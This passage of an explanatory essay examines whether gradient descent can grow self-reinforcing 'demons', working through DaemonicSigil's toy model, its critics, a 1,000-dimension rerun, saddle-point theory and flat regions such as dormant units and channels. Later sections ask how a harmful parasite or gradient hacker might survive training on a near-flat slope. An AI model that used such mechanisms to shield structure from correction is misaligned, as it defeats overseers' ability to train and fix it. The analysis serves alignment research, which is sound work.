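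The drift has the same direction whether y is positive or negative. If q were +1 instead of −1, y would fall steadily, so a wave with positive y would shrink to zero and then grow again with its crests and troughs swapped. Any wave with both p and q nonzero therefore ends up strengthening itself. DaemonicSigil's program picks each wavenumber at random from five values, so for a given wave and its own dial, both are nonzero 16 times out of 25.

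The formula becomes inaccurate for strong waves. Holding y fixed while the ball crosses one wave gives a better average, with θ increasing at a mean speed of √(p² − a²(p² + q²)²y²), apart from a tiny correction. This speed falls to zero when |y| reaches p/(a(p² + q²)), which is 160 for p = 2, q = −1 and a = 0.0025. The ball then cannot get over the next crest and slides along a trough instead.

| y | Growth of y per unit of time | Speed in x, relative to a free ball | Time until the trough traps the ball |
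|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0008 | 99.8% | 11,800 |
| 40 | 0.013 | 97% | 2,200 |
| 80 | 0.054 | 89% | 670 |
| 120 | 0.14 | 73% | 200 |
| 160 | 0.4 | 20% | 0 |

When the wave has reached half its trapping strength, the ball has lost only about a tenth of its speed. The rest of the slowdown happens in the last 670 units of time.

Starting from y = 0 without noise, the process takes about 317,000 units of time, or 1.6 million steps of length 0.2. DaemonicSigil's demon needed a few thousand steps. It was faster mainly because the waves in the full toy vary along 17 directions instead of two, which makes them much steeper. The squared wavenumbers of a typical wave there add up to 34, compared with 5 here, and its squared strength is twice as large, so at the same y it drifts about 14 times as fast. It traps the ball when its dial reaches roughly 8 (for p = 1) or 17 (for p = 2). By step 2,500, noise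 alone will have moved a typical dial about 2.4 away from zero, which skips the slowest part of the growth. Even from there, one typical wave would need close to 10,000 steps. Several waves probably pushed together in the actual run, which fits DaemonicSigil's description of a combination of splotches.

### Inside the trough

The trough runs along a line where 2x − y stays constant, so y rises by two for every unit of x. Progress in x falls to q²/(p² + q²), a fifth of its free rate, while y grows at 0.4 per unit of time and the trough keeps getting deeper. A commenter on *Demons in Imperfect Search* objected that Wentworth's ball and the non-agentic real-life examples have no coupling that lets the walls draw work from the ball to maintain themselves. The toy has such a coupling, because the wave turns the pull along x into growth of y.

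The figure of a fifth assumes steps proportional to the gradient, but DaemonicSigil's program makes every step the same length before adding the noise. For small steps, this changes the ball's speed along its path but not the path's shape. At first the trapped ball moves in x at 45% of its free speed. Once |y| passes about 360, the trough is so steep that each step overshoots the floor and the ball lands up to 0.1 to either side. From then on, ignoring noise, it gains about 32/|y| in x per step, which is 16% of the free rate at |y| = 1,000.

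One reader of the toy model had made a similar guess, that with a fixed step length the slope towards the centre of the valley could use up most of each step and leave little for x₀. DaemonicSigil zoomed in on the charts, found no regular oscillation and attributed the wobbles to noise. Both could be right, since noise as large as the step would hide a regular oscillation and also keep knocking the ball off the valley floor.

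Real networks also show this kind of bouncing. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) describes an optimiser that oscillates between the walls of a valley while its average position moves nearly along the floor. Most of the gradient points across the valley and cancels out over time.

But in real networks the bouncing also works against a demon. *Rod Flow* (2026) explains this with an expansion of the gradient, crediting the idea to Damian and colleagues. When the parameters are a distance d from the valley floor, the gradient contains an extra term equal to d²/2 times the gradient of the curvature, so each step also moves the parameters towards places where the valley is less sharply curved. In the toy's trough, that means towards smaller |y|, but the effect there is far too weak to stop the ball moving outwards. With d at 0.1, it pushes y back at a rate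 below 0.0001, while the trough carries y outwards at 0.4. The effect is this weak partly because the fixed step length keeps the bounces small however steep the walls become. The toy therefore mostly leaves out a tendency that makes sharp troughs harder to stay in during ordinary training.

A single slanting trough slows the ball but can't stop it unless other waves cross the trough. Suppose the splotch also contains a wave a·y·cos(x), which runs straight across the ball's path. At first its slope along the trough is too gentle to matter much, but when |y| reaches about 400, it is steep enough to cancel the remaining pull, and the ball comes to rest in a pit. In 17 dimensions, it generally takes 17 waves with independent directions to block the ball in every direction, and the toy has 80 waves.

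### Loss now and progress later

The one-wave demon grows even when the gradient is exact, and Millidge's five properties describe the noiseless version of the toy model's update. The precision argument doesn't rule out this demon because the argument applies only to structure that currently raises the loss.

In the one-wave example, the trapped ball has reached y ≈ 560 after 1,000 units of time in the trough. Because the ball is in a dip, the wave contributes about −1.3 to the loss, and deleting the demon by setting y to zero, with x unchanged, would raise the loss by that amount. By the deletion test, this demon is not a parasite, and gradient descent is working correctly when it leaves the demon in place. Yet the trapped ball has lowered its loss by only about 200 in that time, while a free ball would have lowered it by 1,000.

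Letting training change more parameters doesn't help here. Gradient descent would weaken a deliberate penalty if its strength were trainable, because the penalty raises the loss. But if the wave's strength a were trainable, gradient descent would increase it once the ball was on the trough floor, because a deeper trough lowers the loss.

The gap between present and later loss exists long before the trough forms. Moving a ball from y = 10 to y = 11 changes the present loss by at most 0.03, up or down depending on where the ball is on the wave. But the move also causes the trough to trap the ball about 1,160 units of time earlier. If the run continues past that point, its final loss is more than 900 higher than it would otherwise have been. To account for this, an optimiser would need the derivative of the final loss with respect to the current y, which depends on the curvature at every point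 along the way. Backpropagation on the current loss computes only the derivative of that loss, and computing it more accurately would make no difference.

The gradient in the trough doesn't point to a way out either. If x stays fixed, the ball at y = 560 has to cross 89 ridges to get back to y = 0, and the first is almost 3 high. The ball would end up only 1.3 higher than it started, but every short move across the trough goes uphill.

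A sceptic can fairly answer that any wrong turn into a poor local minimum also makes later progress worse. But the toy also shows growth, because this trough is deep where the ball meets it as a result of the wave steering the ball towards larger y for thousands of units.

### How much of the feedback is artificial

One reader described the toy model as an artificial feedback loop and asked why a natural search problem would contain anything similar. The reader suggested that patterns might be clever enough to detect which directions strengthen them, or that a pattern might push in such a direction by chance. The reader thought the toy model was an example of the second possibility, but "rigged a bit". DaemonicSigil agreed that the model was contrived and said it provided little information about how common demons are. It was meant to show that a demon could form in a situation simple enough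 to understand completely.

Quintin Pope was harsher in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), a reply to Yudkowsky's pessimism about AI. Pope called the scenario "extremely unnatural" and unlike anything in normal deep learning practice, and said this made it impossible to tell whether it was a valid proof of concept for realistic systems. Deep learning is also well known for avoiding local minima when a model has many parameters, and a later run of the toy example with 1,000 dimensions gave very different results.

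The objection is right that DaemonicSigil chose to multiply each splotch by a component of x, which guarantees that movement in some direction will strengthen each pattern. But the sideways drift comes from how gradient descent crosses any slanting wave, and was not a separate design choice. The loss function does not reward a large |y| over long distances, since the wave is above zero as often as below it. Multiplication is also ordinary in neural networks, where weights in one layer multiply signals that depend on weights in earlier layers, so one parameter often controls the strength of a pattern that other parameters shape.

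The endless repetition is much harder to defend, and it is the largest gap between the toy and real training. To get from y = 10 to the trough, the ball must cross about 3,600 crests, all slanting the same way. If the slant changed at random every few crests, the pushes would mostly cancel, and y would wander instead of accelerating. Wentworth's condition for demons was that bumps that steer well should tend to keep steering well further along, and the toy is built to satisfy it perfectly. Neither DaemonicSigil nor the commenters offered evidence that a trained network's loss has structure that persists like this.

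The toy's loss can also fall forever, whereas the usual training losses can't go below zero, so the pull that feeds the demon must eventually fade in a real network. This may not protect the network, because in the toy a weaker pull makes the demon easier to form. If the pull along x is half as strong, the ball takes longer over each climb, y drifts twice as fast, and the trough traps the ball at |y| = 80 instead of 160. However, a weaker pull also leaves less progress for the demon to prevent.

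Pope also questioned whether preventing demons would be good. If artificial networks form self-reinforcing patterns, brains probably do too, and such patterns might be a key part of how people come to have values. In that case, preventing them in AI systems could be disastrous. Pope added that the idea would sound much less strange if Wentworth had written "attractors" instead of "demons". That is a reasonable point about the name, but a self-reinforcing pattern that helped a network learn good values would be some other kind of attractor, not a demon.

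### Selection or the first snag

Wentworth's idea also requires competition, which growth alone doesn't show. DaemonicSigil accepted a reader's description of the toy model as a contest in which several patterns may have feedback loops and the one that pushes hardest beats the others.

Another reader then reproduced the slowdown with a single dial instead of 16 to plot the landscape, and raised ε from 0.0025 to 0.10. At that strength, a wave with p = 2 and q = −1 traps the ball at |y| = 4 after roughly 900 steps even without noise, well within a run of 5,000 steps. DaemonicSigil first worried that the result might mean the original model didn't rely on selection, but was reassured after trying several random seeds and finding some, such as 1725, that showed no demon.

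The reader wasn't convinced. With seed 1725, the ridges lie exactly at right angles to x₀, a coincidence that should become far rarer with more dimensions. Even with that seed, progress dropped sharply after about 15,000 steps. The reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the ball gets snagged on the first ridge that isn't at right angles to its path, without any serious selection. The one-wave formula supports the point about seed 1725, because q = 0 when the ridges are at right angles to x₀, and the steady drift then disappears. A seed without a demon therefore shows that some landscapes produce no sideways push, not that ridges compete. A run with one dial could hardly settle the question, since it contains only one splotch.

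With more dials, waves can compete to trap the ball first. If two waves have the same shape and their dials start at 20 and 10, the second dial has reached only about 17 when the first reaches 160 and its wave traps the ball. The time a wave needs is roughly inversely proportional to its dial's starting value and to a²|q|(p² + q²)/p, which measures how well the wave steers. A wave can therefore win by steering better or by starting higher, and which wave starts higher depends largely on noise.

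But the wave that deepens first doesn't necessarily suppress the other, and these two in effect reinforce each other in stopping the ball. Once the first trough is deep, the ball moves more slowly along x and spends longer on each slope of the second wave. The second dial then grows nearly twice as fast as before, and its trapping point falls from 160 to about 89. When the dial reaches that point, progress in x drops from a fifth of the free rate to a ninth.

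Real competition requires one wave to push on another wave's dial, which happens in the full toy because each wave can vary along all 16 dials. A strong wave may push another wave's dial back towards zero or further out, so the full toy should contain both competition and mutual reinforcement. Finding out which dominates would require running many seeds and checking whether the winning combinations were the best at steering or merely the first to start growing. Neither DaemonicSigil nor the commenters reported such a comparison. The toy clearly demonstrates self-reinforcement, but it remains weak evidence for a secondary optimiser in Wentworth's sense.

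### Going back to a checkpoint

A commenter on *Demons in Imperfect Search* proposed going back to a checkpoint or starting again, and the toy can test this remedy. In the one-wave example, restoring a recent checkpoint does little good. Suppose the operators notice the stall as soon as the trough traps the ball, and go back 1,000 units of time. The dial is then already at about 66, although the ball is travelling at 93% of its free speed and the loss curve looks healthy. With the same settings, the trough will trap the ball again about 1,000 units later. Going back much further, to when the dial was small, would delay the trapping for longer but not prevent it, because the landscape and the direction of the drift would be the same.

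A fresh start has the same weakness here, but it is more likely to help in the full toy. Different noise can put a different combination of splotches ahead, and some combinations may take much longer to trap the ball. Running several searches and keeping the best would take advantage of this. For a large model, each additional search requires another training run.

If the operators knew the cause, they could fix the slowdown by setting y to zero. The loss would rise by 1.3, but the ball would move at full speed again, and they could repeat this whenever the dial grew. In the toy, they can identify the dial by looking at a chart of 17 numbers. In a network with billions of parameters, a similar direction might be a combination of many weights, and the operators couldn't tell which combination from a slowdown in the loss curve.

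## Whether more dimensions prevent demons

DaemonicSigil's toy model has 17 components, while a large neural network has billions of parameters. One intuition, which favours the sceptics, is that a wall blocks the ball in only one direction, so each extra dimension adds a way round it. The opposite intuition comes from *Demons in Imperfect Search*, where Wentworth expects feedback loops to appear in a "rich enough" search space. More dimensions can hold more patterns for selection to act on.

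In the toy model, a ball in a deep trough can only move along it, so it loses whatever part of its pull points across the trough. If steps are proportional to the gradient, a trough in a space with D dimensions reduces the ball's rate of descent by a fraction 1/D on average. Sixteen independent troughs leave about 6% of the original rate in 17 dimensions, but more than 98% in 1,001.

But each new dial in the toy adds a splotch of five waves, so the number of waves grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. The toy has 80 waves with 16 dials and 5,000 with 1,000 dials, more than enough in both cases to block every direction. The larger pool improves the best single wave only modestly. If the waves' ability to steer follows a bell curve, the best of 80 will typically be 2.4 standard deviations above average, and the best of 5,000 about 3.7. Groups of waves that push together could gain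 much more, since the number of possible groups grows exponentially.

### The rerun with 1,000 dimensions

One reader of the toy model asked whether the same thing would happen in 10,000 dimensions, and how the time before the ball gets stuck depends on the number of dimensions. About two and a half years after DaemonicSigil's post, Ulisse Mini reran the experiment with 1,000 dimensions instead of 16 and 10,000 steps instead of 5,000. The ball seemed to Mini to be heading for a minimum, but Mini wasn't sure whether such a large change in scale called for different settings.

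In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope instead read the run as weak evidence that more dimensions make demons less common. Pope also contrasted such experiments with computer security, where a successful attack usually settles whether a system is broken. Here, Pope argued, people interpreted the results differently, and nobody clearly showed that gradient descent would produce demons under realistic conditions, let alone that such demons would be bad for alignment.

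The run is weak evidence for either reading, because adding dimensions also made the landscape rougher. Mini described it as the same experiment apart from the two changes, so ε presumably stayed at 0.0025 and the step length at 0.2. After T steps, noise alone moves the ball about 0.2√T from its starting point, however many dials there are. At that distance the waves add a slope of about ε√(0.4T) in each direction. With n dials there are n + 1 directions, so the total slope of the waves is about ε√(0.4nT), compared with a main slope of 1.

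| | 16 dials, ε = 0.0025 | 1,000 dials, ε = 0.0025 | 1,000 dials, ε = 0.00032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical dial after 2,500 steps of noise | 2.4 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Total slope of the waves at that point | 0.32 | 2.5 | 0.32 |
| Steps of noise until the waves are as steep as the main slope | 25,000 | 400 | 25,000 |
| Dial at which a typical wave traps the ball (p = 1) | 8 | 0.14 | 1.1 |

With 16 dials, noise alone would take 25,000 steps to make the waves as steep as the main slope, five times the length of DaemonicSigil's run. The ball got stuck much sooner because the dials grew. With 1,000 dials and the same ε, noise makes the waves that steep in about 400 steps, and such a short quiet phase wouldn't stand out on a 10,000-step chart. A stall in such a run needn't involve a demon. A missing build-up doesn't show that demons are rarer either, since there is hardly any time for a build-up in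 this landscape.

The distance between the crests of a typical wave also falls, from about 1.1 to 0.14. This is less than the step length, so a single step straight across a wave can pass over a whole crest.

### A fairer test

Keeping the total slope of the waves constant requires ε to shrink in proportion to 1/√n, to about 0.00032 for 1,000 dials. A single wave then builds up about eight times more slowly than in the original toy, because its dial starts closer to zero. From step 2,500 it would need roughly 80,000 further steps instead of 10,000, which so far supports the sceptics.

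But waves also push on each other's dials, and each wave's average push keeps the same direction. The sum of many pushes with random signs grows with the square root of their number, so the 80 waves of the original toy push a dial about 9 times as hard as one wave does, and 5,000 waves push about 70 times as hard. Dividing the single-wave times by these factors gives roughly 1,100 steps in both cases. DaemonicSigil's demon took about 1,500 steps from its first clear growth to the stall, so the estimate is the right order of magnitude. It suggests that the dials would run away about as soon in 1,000 dimensions as in 16 if the roughness were equal. The estimate ignores correlations between the waves, which could change the answer.

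A complete stop would still take longer, because the waves must cancel the pull along x₀ itself. With the smaller ε, the ball has to travel about 1,000 units sideways before the waves are typically steep enough to do this, compared with about 126 in the original. At 0.2 units per step, that takes at least 5,000 steps. A fair test would therefore need runs of perhaps 50,000 steps, with many random seeds for each of several numbers of dimensions.

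It would also need a control in which fixed numbers replace the dials as multipliers, so the landscape is just as rough but has no feedback. If the ball stalls just as often in the control, the stalls are not evidence of demons.

### Why poor minima should be rare

The general argument that high dimensions protect a search concerns critical points, where the slope is zero. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, argued that saddle points are a bigger obstacle than poor local minima. At a local minimum, the loss must curve upwards in every direction. If each direction were an independent coin toss, the chance of this would be 1 in 65,536 with 16 dimensions and about 1 in 10³⁰¹ with 1,000. The curvatures of a random function aren't independent, but its ratio of saddle points to minima still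 grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

The height of a critical point matters too. Bray and Dean, in *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*, calculated how many critical points a random landscape has at each height and with each number of downward directions. In high dimensions, height and the number of downward directions are closely related. Dauphin and colleagues explain that the curvatures at a critical point form a semicircular distribution, which shifts towards negative values as the loss rises. Nearly all high critical points therefore have many downward directions. The entire semicircle lies above zero only close to the lowest possible loss, so local minima tend to be almost as good as the best one.

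Dauphin and colleagues checked this on small networks that classified shrunken images. They found critical points with Newton's method, which uses curvature to choose its steps and can converge to saddle points as well as minima. Critical points with a higher loss did have a larger share of downward directions. However, the distribution of curvatures was not a semicircle, and many curvatures were close to zero, which implies nearly flat regions around the critical points.

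Such a plateau can look just like a local minimum on a loss curve. In one experiment, a network with seven hidden layers stalled under SGD at an error of 1.0. Dauphin and colleagues then switched to a method that takes larger steps in directions with little curvature, and the error fell to 0.57. Mini could have made the same mistake in thinking the ball was approaching a minimum, since a loss curve can flatten while there is still a way down.

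### Why rarity is not enough

Even if minima are so rare, gradient descent almost never ends at a saddle point. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues proved in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) that from a random starting point, with small enough steps, the probability of converging to any given strict saddle is zero. A saddle point is strict if the loss curves downwards in at least one direction.

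Their example is the function x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2, which has a saddle point at the origin and minima at y = 1 and y = −1. The ball reaches the saddle only if y starts at exactly zero. Any other value, however small, grows until the ball leaves. The general proof shows that the starting points leading to a strict saddle always form an infinitely thin set, like the line y = 0 here. Neural networks often have connected families of critical points instead of isolated ones. Panageas and Piliouras extended the result to that case in 2016, according to *Block Coordinate Descent Only Converge to Minimizers* (2017).

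This theorem doesn't exclude demons. Under it, the ball either ends at a local minimum or descends forever, and both outcomes are possible in the toy model. The ball descends forever unless a demon leaves it in a local minimum.

A count of critical points is a poor guide to where a search ends. Suppose the loss is a sum of 1,000 separate terms, one per parameter, and each term has a good minimum with loss 0, a bad minimum with loss 1 and a single peak between them. Only (2/3)¹⁰⁰⁰ of the critical points are minima, about 1 in 10¹⁷⁶, yet gradient descent ends at one of them. If each parameter is equally likely to fall either way, the final loss will be close to 500, although the best possible is zero. The rarity of minima therefore doesn't protect the search from bad ones. It would be protected if nearly all minima were low, but whether they are depends on the kind of function.

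In an online argument about this point, one critic proposed taking any function with poor local minima and multiplying it by a cosine of one additional coordinate. This multiplies the number of local optima, and repeating the step makes the number grow exponentially with dimension. The defender replied that this construction was adversarial and that the claim concerned problems people actually use deep learning for. That reply is fair, but it makes the claim an empirical one about neural networks rather than a theorem about high dimensions.

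### The time spent near saddle points

Gradient descent could still take a very long time to escape a saddle, even if it almost certainly escapes eventually. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) considers the saddle x₁² − x₂² with a step size of 1/4. Each step halves x₁ and multiplies x₂ by 1.5. A ball that starts a millionth of a unit from the ridge takes about 34 steps to move one unit away, and one that starts a trillionth of a unit from it takes about 68. A single saddle therefore causes only a minor delay unless the ball starts extremely close to the ridge.

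A chain of saddles can put the ball that close to a ridge. While the ball is leaving one saddle, the landscape may curve upwards along the direction the ball will later need to follow to escape the next. Each step then pushes the ball closer to the next ridge, so a longer delay at one saddle causes an even longer one at the next. With the halving and growth rates above, each additional saddle multiplies the total time by about 2.7. If the first saddle takes 10 steps, ten saddles take about 79,000 steps and twenty take about 1.7 billion.

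Du and colleagues built a smooth function with d such saddles in d dimensions, where the delay for plain gradient descent grows exponentially with d. But Zuo (2020), in *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time*, produced a similar delay in only two dimensions.

The chain comes surprisingly close to a demon. Each delay causes more delay, the effect depends on gradient descent using only local slopes, and the loss stays higher than it needs to be. But no patterns compete, and a little noise breaks the loop. If random jolts keep the ball at least a millionth of a unit from each ridge, twenty saddles take about 700 steps. DaemonicSigil's demon grew despite noise as large as the steps themselves, because its ball was on the floor of a trough, where small displacements die away instead of growing.

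In *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017) analysed an algorithm that escapes saddles by adding a small random displacement when the slope becomes very small. The points from which the ball would remain stuck form a thin band around the saddle, and a random displacement is unlikely to land there. They proved a bound on the number of steps needed to reach a nearly flat point with no strong downward curvature. The bound grows with dimension only as the fourth power of a logarithm, in which the dimension is multiplied by other quantities. If those quantities multiply to a billion, going from a thousand dimensions to a billion makes the bound about five times larger.

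*On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) extended the guarantee to stochastic gradients, but the bound on the number of steps then grows faster as the required final slope gets smaller. The proof covers SGD with extra noise. Lee and colleagues caution that the noise from sampling data often isn't strong in every direction.

These bounds are almost independent of dimension only if the slope and curvature don't change faster in larger spaces. With ε fixed, the toy breaks this condition because, after the same number of noisy steps, the steepest curvatures are about eight times larger with 1,000 dials than with 16. Jin and colleagues' theorem therefore doesn't imply that Mini's ball should have kept moving. Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees escape from saddles but not from a poor local minimum.

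### Where descent stops in a random landscape

Physicists study random landscapes because materials such as glass get stuck in high-energy arrangements instead of reaching the lowest one. Bray and Dean note that researchers often identify the onset of the glass transition with the height at which minima begin to dominate the critical points. *Multivariable CLT for critical points* (2024) describes a range of heights in which a random function's critical points are all minima, apart from exponentially rarer exceptions.

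A ball descending from a random point tends to stop near the top of the range of heights where most stationary points are minima. Above that range, there is nearly always a way down. As the ball approaches the boundary, the last downward directions disappear and others become almost flat, so the descent keeps slowing. A standard example is the spherical three-spin model, a random cubic function on a high-dimensional sphere. Its energy per dimension is near zero at a random starting point and about −1.657 at the lowest point. Most stationary points are minima below −2√(2/3), or about −1.633. Leticia Cugliandolo and Jorge Kurchan showed in 1993 that relaxation from a random start approaches this threshold rather than the lowest energy.

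High dimension therefore doesn't guarantee the best result, but the ball in this model still completes more than 98% of the possible descent. The shortfall is larger in related models with more complicated interactions. These shortfalls can occur without a demon. The landscape is equally rough everywhere, and the ball slows because ways down become scarce, not because any wall grows stronger by steering it.

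*Expected number density of critical points of smooth Gaussian random fields* (2026) gives formulas for the number and height of critical points in any dimension, but only for functions with the same statistics everywhere and in every direction. The formulas don't cover the toy, because its waves get steeper as the ball moves away from its starting point. The toy's loss also has no lowest value, so it makes no sense to say that its minima are nearly as good as the best one.

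### How trained networks differ

A network's loss isn't a random function either, and many of its saddle points come from symmetry. If two hidden units compute the same thing, they receive the same corrections, and training can take a long time to separate them. Dauphin and colleagues review earlier work in which networks stayed on such a plateau until their units began to specialise. They also cite a proof by Baldi and Hornik that a network with one hidden layer and only linear operations has saddle points but no poor local minima. This protection is stronger than random functions offer, and it comes from the network's structure, whatever its size.

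The evidence from scale is mixed. Pope points out that larger models learn faster and are more robust, which would be surprising if demons became much more harmful as parameters were added. However, a larger model could reach a lower loss and still do worse than it would have without a demon. In the 2014 experiments by Dauphin and colleagues on small networks, SGD fell further behind the curvature-based method as the networks grew. They attributed this to saddle points, and their result at least shows that extra dimensions don't always make a search easier.

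Zhou and colleagues more recently found that the landscape widens as language models train. Their two models differed in size by less than a factor of two, so the finding provides little evidence about the effect of dimension.

Training may also use fewer directions than the network has parameters. Pope cites an experiment that trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters by adjusting only 40 quantities. If training mostly moves within a small subspace, a wall might need to block only a few dozen directions. But the experimenters derived the 40 directions from earlier training of the full network, so the result doesn't show that a search confined to 40 directions from the start would have found them.

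The coin-toss argument assumes that directions are roughly independent, but training may destroy that independence. One sceptic compared a trained network to a memory chip, where changing any single connection makes things worse and an improvement requires changing many together. The sceptic also doubted that a network could move gradually from one method of multiplication to a quite different one without an increase in loss. The reply was that a large network could contain both methods and shift its output smoothly from one to the other.

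That works if both methods already exist, since any weighted average of two correct answers is correct. But the person who proposed it thought it unlikely that both would develop spontaneously. Once the first method gives the right answers, the error is close to zero, and so is the gradient that would build the second. So even if extra dimensions make a way around possible, gradient descent has almost no gradient to follow towards it.

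## What survives where the loss is flat

Where the loss is flat, gradient descent can neither add nor remove structure, so flat regions are an obvious place to look for structure that survives training. The loss can be flat in three ways. Some changes to a network's parameters have no effect on the loss at all. Others have an effect too small to matter within one training run. And some parts of a network respond only to inputs that never appear in the training data, so changing them leaves the training loss the same, however much it affects the network's behaviour on other inputs.

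### What symmetry preserves

Doubling w₁ and halving w₂ in the two-parameter network is a symmetry, a change to the parameters that leaves the output the same whatever the data. In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) proved that each such symmetry keeps some quantity constant throughout training under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The loss doesn't change along the symmetry, so neither the gradient nor the update has a component in that direction. In this network the constant quantity is w₁² − w₂², and the same conservation law left the parasite's gate open after its signal had gone.

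Many such laws hold in larger networks. A ReLU unit outputs its total input if that is positive, and zero otherwise. Multiplying its incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. The sum of the squared incoming weights minus the sum of the squared outgoing weights therefore stays constant. Many classifiers end with a softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities and gives the same result if every score rises by the same amount. This keeps certain sums of weights constant. Batch normalisation rescales a unit's input to a standard range over each minibatch, so the length of the unit's incoming weight vector doesn't affect the output. That length also stays constant.

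Real steps have a finite length, which breaks the laws that involve squares. In the earlier example, where the weights start at 3 and 0.5, w₁² − w₂² starts at 8.75. One step of size 0.01 brings it to 8.736, and one step of size 0.1 brings it to 7.35. Each step in this network multiplies the quantity by 1 − (step size × error × input)², so small steps always reduce the imbalance. In a unit with batch normalisation, finite steps instead lengthen the weight vector, because each step is at right angles to it. The vector grows until weight decay balances the growth. Even without weight decay, the growth slows because the gradient shrinks as the vector lengthens.

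Kunin and colleagues checked their formulas on VGG-16, an image classifier with millions of parameters, using a step size of 0.1. The measured quantities matched the predictions almost perfectly. The formulas describe 12,751 separate combinations of parameters in a version with batch normalisation. Each minibatch has the same symmetries as the full dataset, so sampling noise doesn't push the parameters along these directions either, except through its interaction with finite steps.

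Training can therefore preserve traces of its random starting point for a very long time. A position along a symmetry can't be a parasite, because it has no effect on the output, but it can affect later learning. The two-parameter network computes the same function with both weights at about 1.22 as it does with weights of 3 and 0.5, but the curvatures are both 6 in the first case and 1 and 36 in the second. Two networks with identical outputs can respond differently to the same step size. This influence on the search isn't reflected in the loss, but it isn't self-reinforcing either. In the two-parameter network, the imbalance gets weaker with every step.

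### Units that never activate

If a ReLU unit's total input is negative for every training example, its output is always zero, so it has no effect on the loss. The gradient for each outgoing weight is zero because it contains that output as a factor. The gradients for the incoming weights are also zero, because they contain the slope of the ReLU, which is zero for negative inputs. Plain SGD therefore leaves all the unit's parameters unchanged.

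Unlike a position along a symmetry, such a unit can store something that later affects the network's output. Its incoming weights may still encode a pattern from earlier in training, and the unit becomes active again if new data or changes in the preceding layers make its total input positive.

Inactive units are common in some kinds of training. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) counts a unit as dormant if its normalised average activity is at or below a chosen threshold. In agents learning Atari games with DQN, a standard method, the share of dormant units rose steadily throughout training. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* reports a related decline in networks that must keep learning new tasks. Many of their units become dormant, others become similar to each other, and the networks eventually learn little better than shallow ones. The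 decline is often severe over many tasks but may not happen over a few.

Here training makes its own later progress worse, which is one of the tests for a demon. It is much less clear that dormancy reinforces itself. A completely inactive unit contributes nothing to the output or to any other parameter's derivative, so the rest of the network trains as if the unit didn't exist, and the unit can't make its neighbours inactive. The rising number of dormant units must have some other cause, perhaps the changing data or units that are only nearly dormant.

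The decline is also avoidable. In *Loss of plasticity*, two modified training methods preserved networks' ability to learn, apparently indefinitely. One, Shrink and Perturb, regularly shrinks the weights and adds a little random noise to them, which gives inactive units a chance to become active again.

### How much harm a faint slope can hide

A parasite raises the loss, so it can't survive in a direction that has no effect on the loss, but it might survive a whole run if the slope against it is small enough. Suppose its parameters start at a distance d from a harmless setting and the loss is a convex function of them. By a standard theorem about gradient flow, after a training time T the parasite adds at most d²/(2T) to the loss. A run of 100,000 steps of size 0.1 has a T of 10,000, so a parasite that starts at a distance of 1 adds at most 0.00005 by the end. To add 0.5, it would have to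 start at a distance of at least 100.

This limit fails if the loss is not convex. Suppose a parasite's signal passes through a sigmoid, a function that rises from 0 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends. If the input is a trainable number b and the output is the network's error, then at b = 20 the loss is about 0.5, but its slope with respect to b is about two billionths. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 would need roughly five billion steps to remove the error by changing b.

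But if the sigmoid's output also passes through a trainable weight, shrinking that weight removes the error quickly, as it did with the two redundant copies of a circuit. A harmful structure can survive on a plateau only if the loss is also flat with respect to every other parameter that could reduce the harm. The staircase functions considered for protecting a gradient hacker have the same problem.

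### Channels to infinity

Some nearly flat regions are normal in small networks. If you replace one hidden unit with two copies that divide its outgoing weight between them, the network's output stays the same for any division, so a point of zero slope becomes a line of such points. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks without bias terms (adjustable constants in each unit's input). Between 10% and 30% of random starts ended on a stable stretch of such a line. With bias terms, nearly all the stable stretches disappeared.

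Martinelli and colleagues also found channels parallel to these lines, and the channels occur even in networks with bias terms. Along a channel, two units' incoming weights become more and more alike while their outgoing weights grow without limit in opposite directions. The loss keeps falling, but extremely slowly.

The contributions of the two units with huge outgoing weights mostly cancel, and what remains is useful. For example, two units with softplus activation, a smooth version of ReLU, might multiply their input by 1.01 and 0.99 and have outgoing weights of 50 and −50. For an input of 1, their combined output is 0.731. Moving the multipliers to 1.005 and 0.995 and doubling the outgoing weights gives 0.731 again. This is the input times the slope of the softplus at that point. The slope is near 0 for very negative inputs and near 1 for very positive ones, so it acts as a gate that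 controls how much of the input gets through. Engineers build such gated linear units into some networks, but here training produces one from two ordinary units.

To see how often this happens, Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,420 small networks from standard random starting points. The networks had a substantial chance of ending in a channel on every dataset tested, and a higher chance when the function to be learned was more jagged. Most had a single hidden layer of 2 to 16 units, though channels also appeared in networks with three hidden layers. Martinelli and colleagues expect channels in large models too, but had not measured how common they are there.

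Of the structures found in real networks, channels look the most like the walled path in Wentworth's fable. As training continues, the floor of a channel gets flatter and its walls get steeper. SGD soon gets stuck near the entrance because the walls become too steep for the step size. At first glance, the network seems to have reached an ordinary flat minimum.

The resemblance stops there. Networks in channels had about the same losses as networks that reached ordinary minima, so there is no sign that the channel kept them from a steep drop. In one worked example, the best possible solution was at the far end of a channel. The growth of the weights also slows itself down, whereas the dial in DaemonicSigil's toy model grew faster and faster before the trough trapped the ball. According to Martinelli and colleagues, the slope along the channel shrinks with the cube of the difference between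 the outgoing weights. This difference therefore grows only as the fourth root of training time, so reaching twice the difference takes 16 times as long.

### Whether training uses only a few steep directions

A direction with little curvature can still have a slope, and the loss can fall gently but steadily along it for a long way. The difference between low curvature and no slope was behind a dispute about how much of a network changes during training.

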